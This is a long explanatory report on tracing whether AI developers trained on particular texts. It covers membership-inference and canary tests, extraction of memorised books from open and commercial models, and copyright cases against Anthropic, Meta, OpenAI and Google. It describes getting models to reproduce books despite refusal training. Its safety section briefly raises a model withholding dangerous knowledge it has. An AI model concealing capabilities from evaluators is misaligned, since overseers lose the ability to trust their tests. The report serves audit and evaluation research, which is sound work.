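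Researchers have tried to estimate the false positive rate without retraining. Most often, they run the test on texts published after the model's training data ends and count how many it flags. But these texts mention people and events that were not in the news before, so the model's loss on them is higher for reasons unrelated to membership. By comparison, a 2024 article from before the cutoff would look like training data even if the developer had never used it.

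Even perfectly matched articles would not fully solve this, because they only show how one model behaves on many articles. The newspaper needs to know how many models trained without the waiting-list article would still behave this way on it. A test could flag none of the later articles and still flag the waiting-list article on half of those models.

Another approach is to compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date, which removes most of the difference in topics. This tests only a few weeks of articles, so it couldn't show whether a model whose data ends in 2025 was trained on an article from March 2024. Stated cutoff dates can also be wrong, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its training data may include some later material. If the developer last crawled the newspaper a year before the cutoff, the test would find nothing because the developer never had the articles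 being compared, even if the model was trained on ten years of earlier ones.

The last workaround compares a published text with unpublished drafts of it. A final version is usually more polished than a draft, so a model may predict it better even without having trained on it. The more serious problem is that once a text is published, other people write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random and could just as easily have chosen "Leo Osborne". A model trained on none of the books would still predict the Harry Potter version better, because the web is full of reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about Harry Potter. The comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had used the books.

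Even an obscure article's text appears in more than one place if other outlets quote it or a partner site reprints it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive membership inference score does not prove that a developer used a specific record, because standard tests do not distinguish the record from close variants of it. A newspaper's original article and a partner site's reprint could produce the same score, even if only the newspaper had refused AI crawlers.

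Zhang and colleagues are right about proof, but not every decision requires it. A regulator deciding whether to demand a developer's records needs only a reasonable suspicion, which a decent test might provide. We can judge how good the tests are by how they perform when the missing comparison is available.

### A controlled experiment on OLMo 2

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, built that comparison for OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute trained the model on four trillion tokens, then on another 50 billion in an intermediate stage. It also published the data and the random seed, so the researchers could repeat the intermediate stage exactly, except for the documents they swapped in.

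The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mostly research papers from arXiv, Wikipedia pages and posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. The two documents in a pair came from the same kind of source, had similar lengths and were about equally predictable to the model beforehand. One document from each pair, chosen at random, was added to the training data. The inserted documents made up 0.135% of the tokens. For comparison, the researchers used the institute's own released model, which was trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions.

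The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document appeared once and neither document shared a passage of 40 words or more with the earlier training data. In 85.4% of these pairs, the inserted document's likelihood rose more than its partner's, relative to the twin. The average difference was small, making each token about 2% more probable.

The test was enough to prove that training leaves a trace, but not to identify individual documents. With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a 1% false-positive rate, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. A refined score that allowed for random variation within each document caught 8.8%.

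No real auditor would have an exact twin, so the researchers also tried weaker references:

| Compared with | AUC | Matched pairs needed to detect a collection |
|---|---|---|
| No reference model | 0.52–0.57 | – |
| The published model from before the intermediate stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The exact twin | 0.767 | 13 |

A retrained model is nearly as good as the twin, but an auditor can train one only if the developer has published its data and methods. In that case the auditor could search the corpus instead. For a closed model, the auditor will usually have a poor reference or none, and the tests that need no reference do barely better than guessing.

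Some kinds of text are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each kind of document, the test detected 52.0% of StackExchange posts, which are short and often formulaic, but only 5.5% of full arXiv papers. The researchers did not test news articles.

For arXiv papers, the average effect grew in proportion to the number of copies. The share detected at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. These figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs for each number of repeated copies. They suggest that a widely republished article is far easier to detect than one on a single site, unless the developer removes duplicates.

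The trace weakened as the stage went on, and documents inserted early kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. But after the researchers put both models through the institute's full post-training recipe for making an assistant, 89% of the average effect remained, although the AUC fell to 0.697.

The experiment covers one small model and one late stage of training. Larger models memorise more, so the tests might work better on them. But the researchers placed each document at the start of a block of training text, which makes detection easier, and even their "retrained" reference used exactly the right data.

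### What a positive result means

A 1% false-positive rate does not mean that a flagged article has a 99% chance of having been used. That probability also depends on how many of the candidate articles the developer used. Suppose the newspaper tests 10,000 articles with the rates from the twin comparison, 3.8% and 1%:

| Articles the developer used | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged article was used |
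|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 190 | 50 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 38 | 90 | 30% |
| 500 | 19 | 95 | 17% |
| 20 | about 1 | 100 | under 1% |

The newspaper is trying to find out which row it is in, and it learns almost nothing from a negative result. If the developer used half of the articles, an article the test did not flag would still have about a 49% chance of having been used.

### Testing a whole collection

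Weak evidence from many documents can add up. Banaei and colleagues estimate that 13 matched pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting that a developer had trained on a collection, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a newspaper with thousands of articles, testing whether a developer trained on the collection is therefore much more promising than testing whether it trained on a particular article.

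But the unused documents have to match the suspected ones closely. In the experiment, arXiv papers that the researchers had kept out of training still became more predictable, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. This spillover was almost twice as large as the effect of including a paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused arXiv papers with unused StackExchange posts, the test wrongly reported the papers as used in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more documents does not help, because all of them have the same bias.

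Dataset inference, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues proposed in 2024, is the best-known test of whether a model was trained on a particular collection. The tester computes several membership scores for the suspected collection and for a similar one that the developer can't have used, gives the most weight to the scores that best separate the two, and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. The test works only if both collections come from the same distribution, and such pairs are difficult to find.

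Its results on models with known training data are mixed. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) ran it on a model they had trained on five datasets, and it detected two. A later version uses AI-generated text in place of the unused collection. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reports that this version was right in only 12 of 32 cases, mainly because the generated text differed too much from real text.

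*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, November 2026) presents the most complete method so far. It divides each document into chunks, combines several membership scores for each chunk, and then combines the chunk results so that a few strongly memorised passages aren't averaged away. The result is compared with scores from documents known to be unused to assess whether the developer used a given document, whether it used any of the collection, and which documents it most likely used, with a limit on the expected share of false accusations.

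In a test on scientific papers with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the method detected 15.6% of the papers used in training at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 3.8% for Min-K%, a common score based on a text's least predictable tokens. If the developer had used half of a collection, the method detected this about 75% of the time with 30 papers and every time with 100. However, it could identify fewer than 10% of the individual papers used while keeping the expected share of false identifications to 10%.

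The test did much better on fine-tuning data, the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model, often training on them several times. When a model had been trained twice on a set of medical questions and answers, the test identified 53% of the records used, at a 1% false-positive rate.

Neither approach resolves Zhang and colleagues' objection, which applies to collections as well as single articles. Niu and colleagues prove that their error rates hold if the unused documents are exchangeable with the suspected ones, meaning that nothing except training distinguishes their scores. They also prove that a departure from this condition raises the error limit by no more than the size of the departure, but nobody can measure that departure for a closed model. In one setting of the medical experiment, using more long answers in the comparison set pushed false accusations above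 the 10% limit. The framework also needs some documents whose use is already known, which Niu and colleagues suggest getting through the developer.

A developer could supply the missing comparison by randomly leaving out a small share of each source before training and recording which documents it left out. An auditor would then have comparable unused documents, as in the OLMo 2 experiment. This would take the developer little effort, but a developer willing to do it would probably also be willing to tell the newspaper what it had used.

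### Rewritten training data

All these tests assume that the developer trained on the text as published. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) examined what happens if a developer first has another model paraphrase the text. They adapted a three-billion-parameter model to five datasets, using either the original texts or paraphrases, and then tested for the originals.

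The strongest test, which used a reference model, had an AUC of 0.903 on Wikipedia text when the developer trained on the originals. Paraphrasing the text reduced this to 0.752, and also removing names, numbers, dates and document structure reduced it to 0.572, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. For arXiv papers, the share detected at a 1% false-positive rate was 20% with the originals, 7.7% with paraphrases and 1.3% when those details were also removed. AI judges rated the model trained on paraphrases slightly higher than the one trained on the originals, so avoiding detection did not seem to make the model worse.

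These figures come from a form of fine-tuning that changes only a small set of added weights. When Ertan and colleagues retrained all the weights, AUCs were still 0.7 to 0.8 after the paraphrasing. Still, the problem can arise even when developers aren't hiding anything, since many have models rewrite source material to produce training data. The newspaper's refusal would be just as relevant to the copy used for that rewriting.

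In *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) look for traces of training data that survive paraphrasing. They sample text from the suspect model and compare its meaning and word choice with the owner's data. In one example, they trained a model on conversations between patients and doctors from an online clinic. Characteristic words such as "query" and "consult" kept appearing in its answers even when the training data had been paraphrased, while an ordinary membership test wrongly identified synthetic conversations as the training data.

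This is a promising way to audit specialised fine-tuning data, but the conclusion depends on what else the auditor compares with the model. The example contrasts the clinic's conversations with ones written by ChatGPT, which have a noticeably different style. It would be much harder to distinguish them from the conversations of another clinic whose doctors wrote similarly. The method also needs a whole dataset with a recognisable style, so it would not help the freelance journalist with one article.

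### Testing for non-use

A company may want to check that a model it plans to buy was not trained on restricted data, or a developer may want to show that it respected a refusal. A membership test that finds no match does not establish either, because these tests often miss data that was used in training.

Shetty and colleagues at JPMorgan designed PRISM to test whether a model was trained on a particular dataset. Models that have not trained on a dataset tend to agree on which of its documents are hardest to predict, and training on the dataset disrupts that ranking. The auditor takes a reference model too old to have included the dataset and trains a copy of it on the dataset while making the copy imitate the suspect model. If the suspect model's ranking is closer to the original reference model's than to the trained copy's, the auditor counts this as evidence that the developer did not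 use the dataset.

In the main experiment, PRISM correctly cleared four models on all eight datasets and did not clear a model that the researchers had trained on those datasets. It also cleared that model on seven of eight sets of similar documents that the researchers had held out of its training, and was inconclusive on the other. PRISM needs only about 150 documents.

The test depends heavily on the choice of reference model, however. When the researchers used a reference with 160 million parameters instead of one billion, the test wrongly indicated that the suspect model had not been trained on three of the four datasets they tried. The suspect model had only 410 million parameters. An auditor of a leading commercial model will almost always have a reference much weaker than that model, and no known cases to check it against. PRISM also assumes that the developer used either all of a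 dataset or none of it, which is rarely true of a newspaper's archive after filtering. For now, it would be risky to accept a finding that a dataset was not used as proof that a developer had honoured a refusal.

### Planted marks

A publisher can avoid the missing comparison by planning ahead. Zhang and colleagues show that a test is sound if the publisher adds a canary, a random string planted in published material so that its later appearance in a model can be tested. It works like this:

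1. Before publication, the newspaper draws one string at random from a set X, with every string equally likely, and records its choice.
2. It puts the string in its articles, for example in a part of the page that readers don't see.
3. Once the model is out, it ranks all the strings in X by the model's loss, lowest first.
4. It concludes that the developer used its material if its own string is among the first *k*.

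Suppose the developer did not use the material. The model's ranking of the strings would then have been the same whichever one the newspaper had drawn. At most *k* strings can be in the first *k* places, so the chance that a random draw picked one of them is at most *k* divided by the number of strings:

FPR ≤ k / |X|

This is true of every model trained without the string, so it is true on average over all the training runs the developer might have done. The newspaper doesn't need to retrain anything, because the randomness comes from its own draw.

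If the string is a random nine-digit number, X contains a billion strings. Counting a top-ten rank as a detection gives a false-positive rate of at most 10 / 1,000,000,000, or one in 100 million. If the newspaper gave 5,000 articles their own numbers and tested them all, the chance of any false alarm would be at most one in 20,000. By contrast, a membership test with a 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag about 50 of 5,000 unused articles.

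To avoid computing a billion losses, the newspaper could compare its number with 999 others drawn at random. The lowest false-positive rate it could then establish is one in 1,000, which is probably enough for most purposes.

The newspaper must draw the number at random and be able to prove that it did so before the model came out, for instance by giving a hash of the number to someone else. Otherwise it could look for a number that the model happens to predict well and claim to have planted it. The string must also be meaningless, so that nobody writes about it.

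A canary shows that the developer trained on some copy of the marked text, but not where the copy came from, because a partner site may reproduce the hidden number along with the article. But if the newspaper gave CCBot one number and GPTBot another, a positive result would indicate which crawler had collected the text. If it changed the number on the day it began refusing AI crawlers, a positive result for the new number would show that the text came from a copy made after the refusal, which none of the other tests on a finished model can show.

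### How often a mark has to appear

The bound limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the test will detect anything. A number that appears once among trillions of tokens will probably leave too faint a trace to detect.

In 2024 Matthieu Meeus and colleagues tested "copyright traps", made-up sentences hidden in books, by training a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Medium-length traps repeated 100 times were undetectable, while traps of 100 tokens repeated 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75, a modest result for so much hidden text. Their test had no bound on false positives, although drawing the traps at random and ranking them would provide one.

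Larger models may need fewer repetitions. Also in 2024, Johnny Wei, Ryan Wang and Robin Jia looked for random-looking codes that happened to be in the training data of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters. They could reliably detect codes that occurred at least 90 times. A newspaper that put the same code in every article would easily exceed 90 occurrences, provided the code survived the developer's processing.

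To watermark a text, a program secretly divides the vocabulary at random into "green" and "red" words and rewrites the text to favour green ones. A model trained on the result tends to favour them too. According to Zhang and colleagues, this preference is detectable with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. However, few editors would let a program change their wording, and 5% of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would be almost 300 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has.

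In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) mark text without changing its wording by inserting sequences of invisible characters. Each mark has two parts, a cue and a reply. The auditor gives the model text containing the cue and checks whether its answer contains the reply, then repeats the test with marks that nobody has used.

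Li and colleagues fine-tuned two models with seven billion parameters on collections of about 1,000 blog posts, poems or news articles, usually with 40 marked documents. The test detected 29 of 30 marks, and the models never produced the reply tied to an unused mark in more than 100,000 attempts. The test guarantees only a 1% false-positive rate, because the researchers ranked each real mark against 99 unused ones. This is the most convincing result for any planted mark, but it applies only to fine-tuning. The researchers do not claim that their marks would work in pre-training, where a newspaper's articles are most likely to be used.

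### Deduplication, filtering and closed interfaces

Repetition makes a mark detectable, but it also makes developers more likely to remove it. The Olmo 3 developers cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more. A 100-token trap is close to that length, so a slightly lower cutoff could reduce 1,000 copies to one. A nine-digit number is short enough to escape this filter, but only if the articles around it differ.

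Filters can also remove marks by accident. A program that extracts the main text of a web page may drop a hidden string along with menus and advertisements, and a quality filter may reject pages with too much gibberish. Li and colleagues found that their invisible characters survived six standard cleaning procedures, including those used for C4, Dolma and FineWeb. A developer who knew about the marks could strip them with a few lines of code or have a model rewrite the text. Removing marks makes it harder to detect that a text was used for training, but a positive result is still just as reliable.

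The other obstacle is that ranking strings by loss requires the probabilities that the model assigns to given text, which many companies don't provide. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that dataset inference has the same limitation and tests the tokenizer instead, the component that splits text into tokens. But a developer may have built the tokenizer from different data than the model, so a positive result might show only that the text was used for the tokenizer. Li and colleagues' test doesn't require probabilities because it uses only the model's written answers.

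A regulator could solve the access problem for canaries fairly easily by requiring developers to return the loss for a list of strings on request. The newspaper would send 1,000 numbers without revealing which one it had planted, and the developer would not have to disclose any of its data. A dishonest developer could search its own corpus for the numbers and falsify the losses, so the regulator would need some power to check them. Even so, this would burden a company much less than opening its corpus to an inspector.

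Such a rule would not help with the waiting-list article, which the newspaper published without a mark in March 2024. Of the methods Zhang and colleagues consider sound, only extraction can still be used on text that is already online. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce a passage too long and distinctive for the match to be a coincidence.

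## Extracted text and court records

A long word-for-word passage in a model's output is much better evidence of training than a statistical score, because a model would almost never produce it by chance. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured just how rare this is. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. That is the product of the probabilities for each token:

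p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

The product shrinks quickly. Even if the model gave every correct token a 90% chance, p would be only about 0.5%. The researchers counted a passage as extracted if p was at least 0.1%, meaning the model would reproduce it at least once in 1,000 tries on average.

To check for false alarms, they ran the same test on a novel published after the training cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, the most likely of roughly 62,000 passages had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion, which is ten trillion times lower than the threshold.

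The main weakness of this evidence is that extraction shows some copy of a passage was in the training data, but not which one. In another check, Microsoft's Phi-4, whose training data did not include whole copyrighted books, could reproduce text from four places in a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates. These were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama, and Phi-4 had presumably learned them from other pages. Similarly, if a model reproduced the newspaper's waiting-list article, the developer could have taken it from the partner site's reprint.

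### Two hundred books

Cooper and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books, on 14 models with downloadable weights. They chose half the books at random, and the other half included popular titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

Most models had memorised very little of most books. Even Llama 3.1 70B, which memorised the most, could reproduce only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages. But it had memorised nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It generated a nearly exact copy of the whole of the latter when given just the opening words.

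The table shows how much of two books the researchers could extract, counting only passages with a probability of at least 1%. Books3 was in the training data of all three models.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 0.3% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.3% |

Richard Kadrey, who wrote *Sandman Slim*, is the lead plaintiff in the authors' case against Meta. Meta had trained on his book, but extraction would have given him almost no evidence of this. The Pythia result for *Harry Potter* is just as misleading, since an auditor who tested only that model might have concluded that its developers never used the book.

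The result also depends on how much context the auditor gives the model. The researchers could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50 tokens of context, and nearly 80% with 800 tokens.

### Commercial models

Companies that sell access to a model usually withhold its probabilities and train it to refuse requests for copyrighted text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether extraction still works under these conditions. In August and September 2025, they tried to recover thirteen books from four models and compared the output with the originals, counting only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

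The researchers recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them. The researchers also mostly picked books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised heavily, so the results aren't representative of books in general. Even so, most of their attempts recovered no more than 10% of a book.

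A novel published in July 2025, after all four models' training data ends, served as a control, and none of the models produced any of its text. But they also produced none of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance that is in Books3. An outsider can't tell whether the developers left that book out or the models didn't memorise it.

A refusal also doesn't show whether a model has memorised a text. GPT-4.1's refusal to continue past the first chapter of *Harry Potter* shows that OpenAI's safeguards worked, but the model may still have memorised the second. As with Apertus, the better a company prevents its model from copying authors' work, the less evidence those authors can get from it.

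Evidence from a commercial model can also disappear. By the end of November 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat interface. Anyone hoping to use a model's output in a dispute should save it with the date and the model version.

None of this is likely to help with the waiting-list article. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, and a regional news story probably appears once or twice. The easiest texts to extract therefore tend to have the most copies online, which makes it hardest to establish where the developer got them.

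### Bartz v. Anthropic

A court can order a company to hand over its files and make its employees answer questions under oath. That is how the public learned where Anthropic obtained millions of books.

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. They began with public information about The Pile, an open dataset that contained Books3. During discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must give the other relevant evidence, they learned that Anthropic had also downloaded at least five million books from Library Genesis and two million from Pirate Library Mirror, two collections of pirated works. Neither a survey of robots.txt files nor a test of Anthropic's crawler would have revealed these downloads.

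In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's training on the books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. According to Ertan and colleagues, he relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, without any technical analysis of a model. Ahmed and colleagues point out that the plaintiffs had not shown that Claude could reproduce substantial parts of their books.

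The ruling on acquisition exposed Anthropic to enormous damages, and the company settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) followed on 20 July 2026. The settlement depends on a list of 482,460 works, which is probably the most detailed public trace yet from individual titles to compensation. It works as follows:

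1. The book had to be in one of the two pirate collections, in a version that Anthropic downloaded.
2. It needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, so that the lawyers could identify it.
3. Somebody had to have registered it with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication and before Anthropic's download, or within three months of publication.
4. The settlement's administrator looked for the owners, using records from publishers, authors' groups and the Copyright Office, and contacted them.
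5. Owners who claimed a work share about $3,000, less costs and fees. For most books, author and publisher can use a default split or follow their contract.

By April 2026, owners had claimed 91.3% of the works on the list. Tracing owners is one of the hardest parts of any audit, but the registration rule had made it easier here by removing most of the difficult cases. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) puts the two pirate collections at around seven million works and says that most were foreign or had no US registration, so the list covers only about 7% of them. Some authors objected that the list also left out eligible books. According to Courthouse News Service's *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement* (2026), one told the judge that the list treated each registration number as a single work, even if the registration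 covered several books.

The list connects a title to a pirated file but not to a model, so it also leaves the trace incomplete. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay authors after using pirated copies to train Claude. But Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the authors' own lawyers, reports that Anthropic has certified that it trained none of its released models on the pirated copies. If so, the settlement compensates authors for the downloading, and a listed book may or may not have been in Claude's training data. Anthropic also bought and scanned millions of printed books, so a released model could have been trained on a lawful copy of the same book.

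The settlement will make this harder to check later, because Anthropic must destroy the pirated files and any copies made from them. Authors understandably wanted that, but an auditor would have preferred a court to keep a sealed copy. Authors can still sue over Claude's outputs and over anything Anthropic did on or after 25 August 2025, because the settlement doesn't cover those claims.

### The authors' case against Meta

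Kadrey and other authors sued Meta in 2023. Meta had already named Books3 as a source for the first Llama model, so the authors could show more easily than most plaintiffs that their books were used. Discovery then produced internal messages showing that employees had downloaded books from Library Genesis by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, and had worried about doing so on company equipment.

In January 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected Meta's request to keep large parts of the court record secret. He found that Meta wanted to avoid bad publicity, not to protect information that competitors could use. Without that decision, much of what outsiders know about Meta's use of pirate libraries might still be sealed.

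They also disagreed about what Meta had done during the downloads. BitTorrent normally uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading it, so Meta might have distributed pirated books as well as copied them. Meta said it had taken steps to limit uploading. A finished model contains no trace of an upload, so only Meta's records and engineers could show what had happened.

Chhabria ruled for Meta on training in June 2025, mainly because the authors had presented too little evidence that Llama harmed the market for their books. He left the claim about uploading for later. Extraction had not helped the authors either, since the experts in the case could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. This fits what Cooper and colleagues found for *Sandman Slim*.

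### The New York Times and OpenAI

The New York Times first relied on extracted text in its case against OpenAI and Microsoft. Its December 2023 complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had put parts of the articles into its prompts. That objection matters for deciding who is responsible for the copying, but much less for tracing, because the model could not have supplied the rest of an article, in any number of attempts, unless its training data contained the text.

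The examples covered a tiny part of the newspaper's archive, so its lawyers also wanted to search the training data. OpenAI gave them access through two virtual machines under its control. The lawyers had spent more than 150 hours searching when, in November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased the results stored on one machine. The company recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and some of the file names. The Times told the court that it could no longer tell from the recovered files where OpenAI had used its articles. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed the problem on a settings change the newspaper had requested.

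The Times did not accuse OpenAI of deliberately erasing the results, but argued that the company was much better placed to search its own data. This seems right, because OpenAI's engineers knew how the data was organised, while the newspaper was paying experts to work that out and then redo a week's work.

Book authors suing OpenAI in California received access on stricter terms. Their representatives had to visit a secure room at the company's San Francisco office and use a computer with no internet connection. They signed a confidentiality agreement, left recording devices outside and could take notes but not copy the data. These conditions protect other people's works and OpenAI's trade secrets, but they also prevent anyone outside the case from repeating the search.

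Training data can also be deleted before anyone inspects it. In a related case, OpenAI disclosed that it had deleted two collections of books used to train GPT-3. It said it deleted them in 2022 because it no longer used them. Lawyers can still ask employees what the collections contained, but they can't search them for a particular book.

The next big dispute in the Times case was over outputs. In November 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI objected that nearly all of them were irrelevant and that disclosure would invade users' privacy. The conversations could show how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles for ordinary users, but they would be a poor substitute for the training corpus, because most of it will never appear in a conversation.

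### Song lyrics and a dolphin story

Two European cases show how much the form of the output matters. In the first, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled largely for GEMA. It compared the outputs with the lyrics and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

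OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics, so GEMA needed extraction only to prove that the model still contained them. The court held that both the memorised lyrics inside the model and the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers were infringing copies, and that the EU's text-mining exception did not cover them. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, not the users who had asked for them. OpenAI's appeal was still pending when Ahmed and colleagues published their study in January 2026.

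The Hungarian publisher Like Company, which sued Google over Gemini, had much weaker evidence. Rijo (2026) describes its one example in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. In July 2023, the publisher's website reported that a singer wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to Lake Balaton. When somebody later asked Gemini to summarise the article, it described a 25-by-15-metre pool and critics who feared for the dolphins, neither of which the article mentioned.

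A summary like this can't show that Google trained on the article. A chatbot that can search the web can retrieve a page it was never trained on, and a chatbot can also invent details about a page it has not read. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that the publisher's articles were in Gemini's training data. The European Copyright Society had already called the case "factually murky".

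Anyone who tests a chatbot for memorised text should turn off its web search or use a version without it. Otherwise, a word-for-word copy may show only that the chatbot had just opened the page.

Szpunar also set the training questions aside on legal grounds. The publisher relied on a special right that covers the online use of press publications, and he does not consider training an online use. In case the judges disagree, he added that the text-mining exception generally permits training. The judges were only beginning their deliberations when the Court of Justice of the European Union issued its press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). Schrepel (2026) still described the case as pending on 16 November in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, and the court had issued no judgment by early December.

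### Who can get this evidence

Extraction is fairly cheap. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments using 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, an average of about three hours per experiment. In the four-book comparison that Ahmed and colleagues report in detail, a run on a commercial model cost between $0.16 and about $135. The researchers' time surely cost much more, but a university or a large publisher could afford both.

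Litigation is far more expensive. The lawyers in the Anthropic case agreed to ask for no more than 25% of the settlement, or $375 million, and the court granted their request only in part. Running the claims process will cost about $15 million, or roughly $31 per listed work. A case of this size pays for itself only because it covers hundreds of thousands of works.

It helped that all these owners had the same complaint, since Anthropic had downloaded their books from the same two collections. Cooper and colleagues argue that a class action over memorisation would be much harder, because a model may have memorised one author's novel and almost none of another's, and the amount can vary even between books by the same author. A lawsuit about how a company acquired its data is therefore more likely to uncover evidence for a large group than one about what the model can reproduce.

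The freelance journalist who wrote the waiting-list article would have little chance of bringing either. In the United States, she would normally have to register the article before suing over it, if it counts as a US work. If she registered it late, she could not claim statutory damages, which a court can award without proof of financial loss. A lawyer would be unlikely to take the case for a single article. Even to reach discovery, she would need a plausible reason to think the developer had copied her work, which is partly what she would be suing to find out.

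Even when a litigant wins access to training data, outsiders may learn nothing. Protective orders usually restrict training data and internal documents to lawyers and experts, and a settlement can end the case before a trial makes them public. In the Anthropic case, some filings stayed sealed until January 2026, months after the parties had settled. If authors and publishers disagree about how to divide a settlement payment, the contracts they submit will remain sealed. Those contracts could help an auditor check consent by showing who had the right to permit AI training.

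### Shifting the burden of proof

Since developers hold the evidence, some lawmakers want them to prove that they did not use a work. A bill that three French senators introduced in December 2025 would presume that a developer used a work if some sign in the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible, unless the developer proved otherwise. Under such a rule, a record that the developer's crawler had visited the newspaper's site might be enough to shift the burden of proof to the developer.

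The TRAIN Act, a US bill that Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would let copyright owners subpoena an AI developer's training records if they believed in good faith that the developer had used their work. If the developer did not comply, a court would presume that the developer had copied the work unless it proved otherwise.

Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026) reports that the European Parliament voted in March 2026 to call for disclosure on a much larger scale, through a European register of every copyrighted work used in training and whether the artist had opted out. The vote does not bind the Commission. A complete register would answer the newspaper's question, but web corpora contain billions of documents, most of them with no reliable record of who owns them.

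Developers object that the rule would make them prove a negative, which is partly true. They can search a corpus for an article's exact words, but they may miss a translation or a paraphrase, and if another company's model wrote synthetic text for them, they can't search that model's training data. The objection is weaker for verbatim copies, because indexing a corpus costs a small fraction of what training does. A company that has deleted its corpus would struggle to defend itself, but the rule would give developers a good reason to keep theirs.

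The risk of false presumptions is more serious. Developers such as Olmo 3's discard most of what they take from Common Crawl, so a court that presumed use whenever a page was in the archive would often be wrong. A large company could correct the mistake with a search, but a small one might face thousands of speculative claims and settle some because answering them would cost more.

For that reason, the American approach seems better. It puts the burden on a developer only after the developer fails to answer a question about a specific work, so honest companies can avoid the presumption by keeping decent records. It would still need a way to check the answers, such as a hash of the corpus deposited with an outside body before training.

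A presumption of use would also not settle whether the use was legal. Alsup accepted that Anthropic had trained on the authors' books and still ruled that the training was lawful. In the Like Company case, a presumption might have made up for the missing evidence that Google had used the articles, but Szpunar would still have rejected the training questions, because he does not think the press publishers' right covers training.

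## What training-data audits add to safety evaluation

Courts and publishers want to see training data to learn whose work is in it. Safety evaluators want to see it because tests of finished models leave some questions unanswered. They mostly test these models by asking for dangerous instructions or by setting up situations in which a model could misbehave. Such tests can't show whether the test questions were in the training data, or whether the model lacks a piece of dangerous knowledge or merely withholds it. They also can't rule out that an untested phrase would change the model's behaviour.

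### Test questions in the training data

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Contamination, the presence of those questions or their answers in a model's training data, inflates the model's scores. It can happen without cheating, because benchmark creators often take material from the public web and publish the finished questions, which other people copy into papers, forums and code repositories that crawlers collect.

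SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, had this problem from the start. In each of its 500 tasks, the model gets a description of a problem in a popular open-source Python project and has to fix it. The programmers' fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

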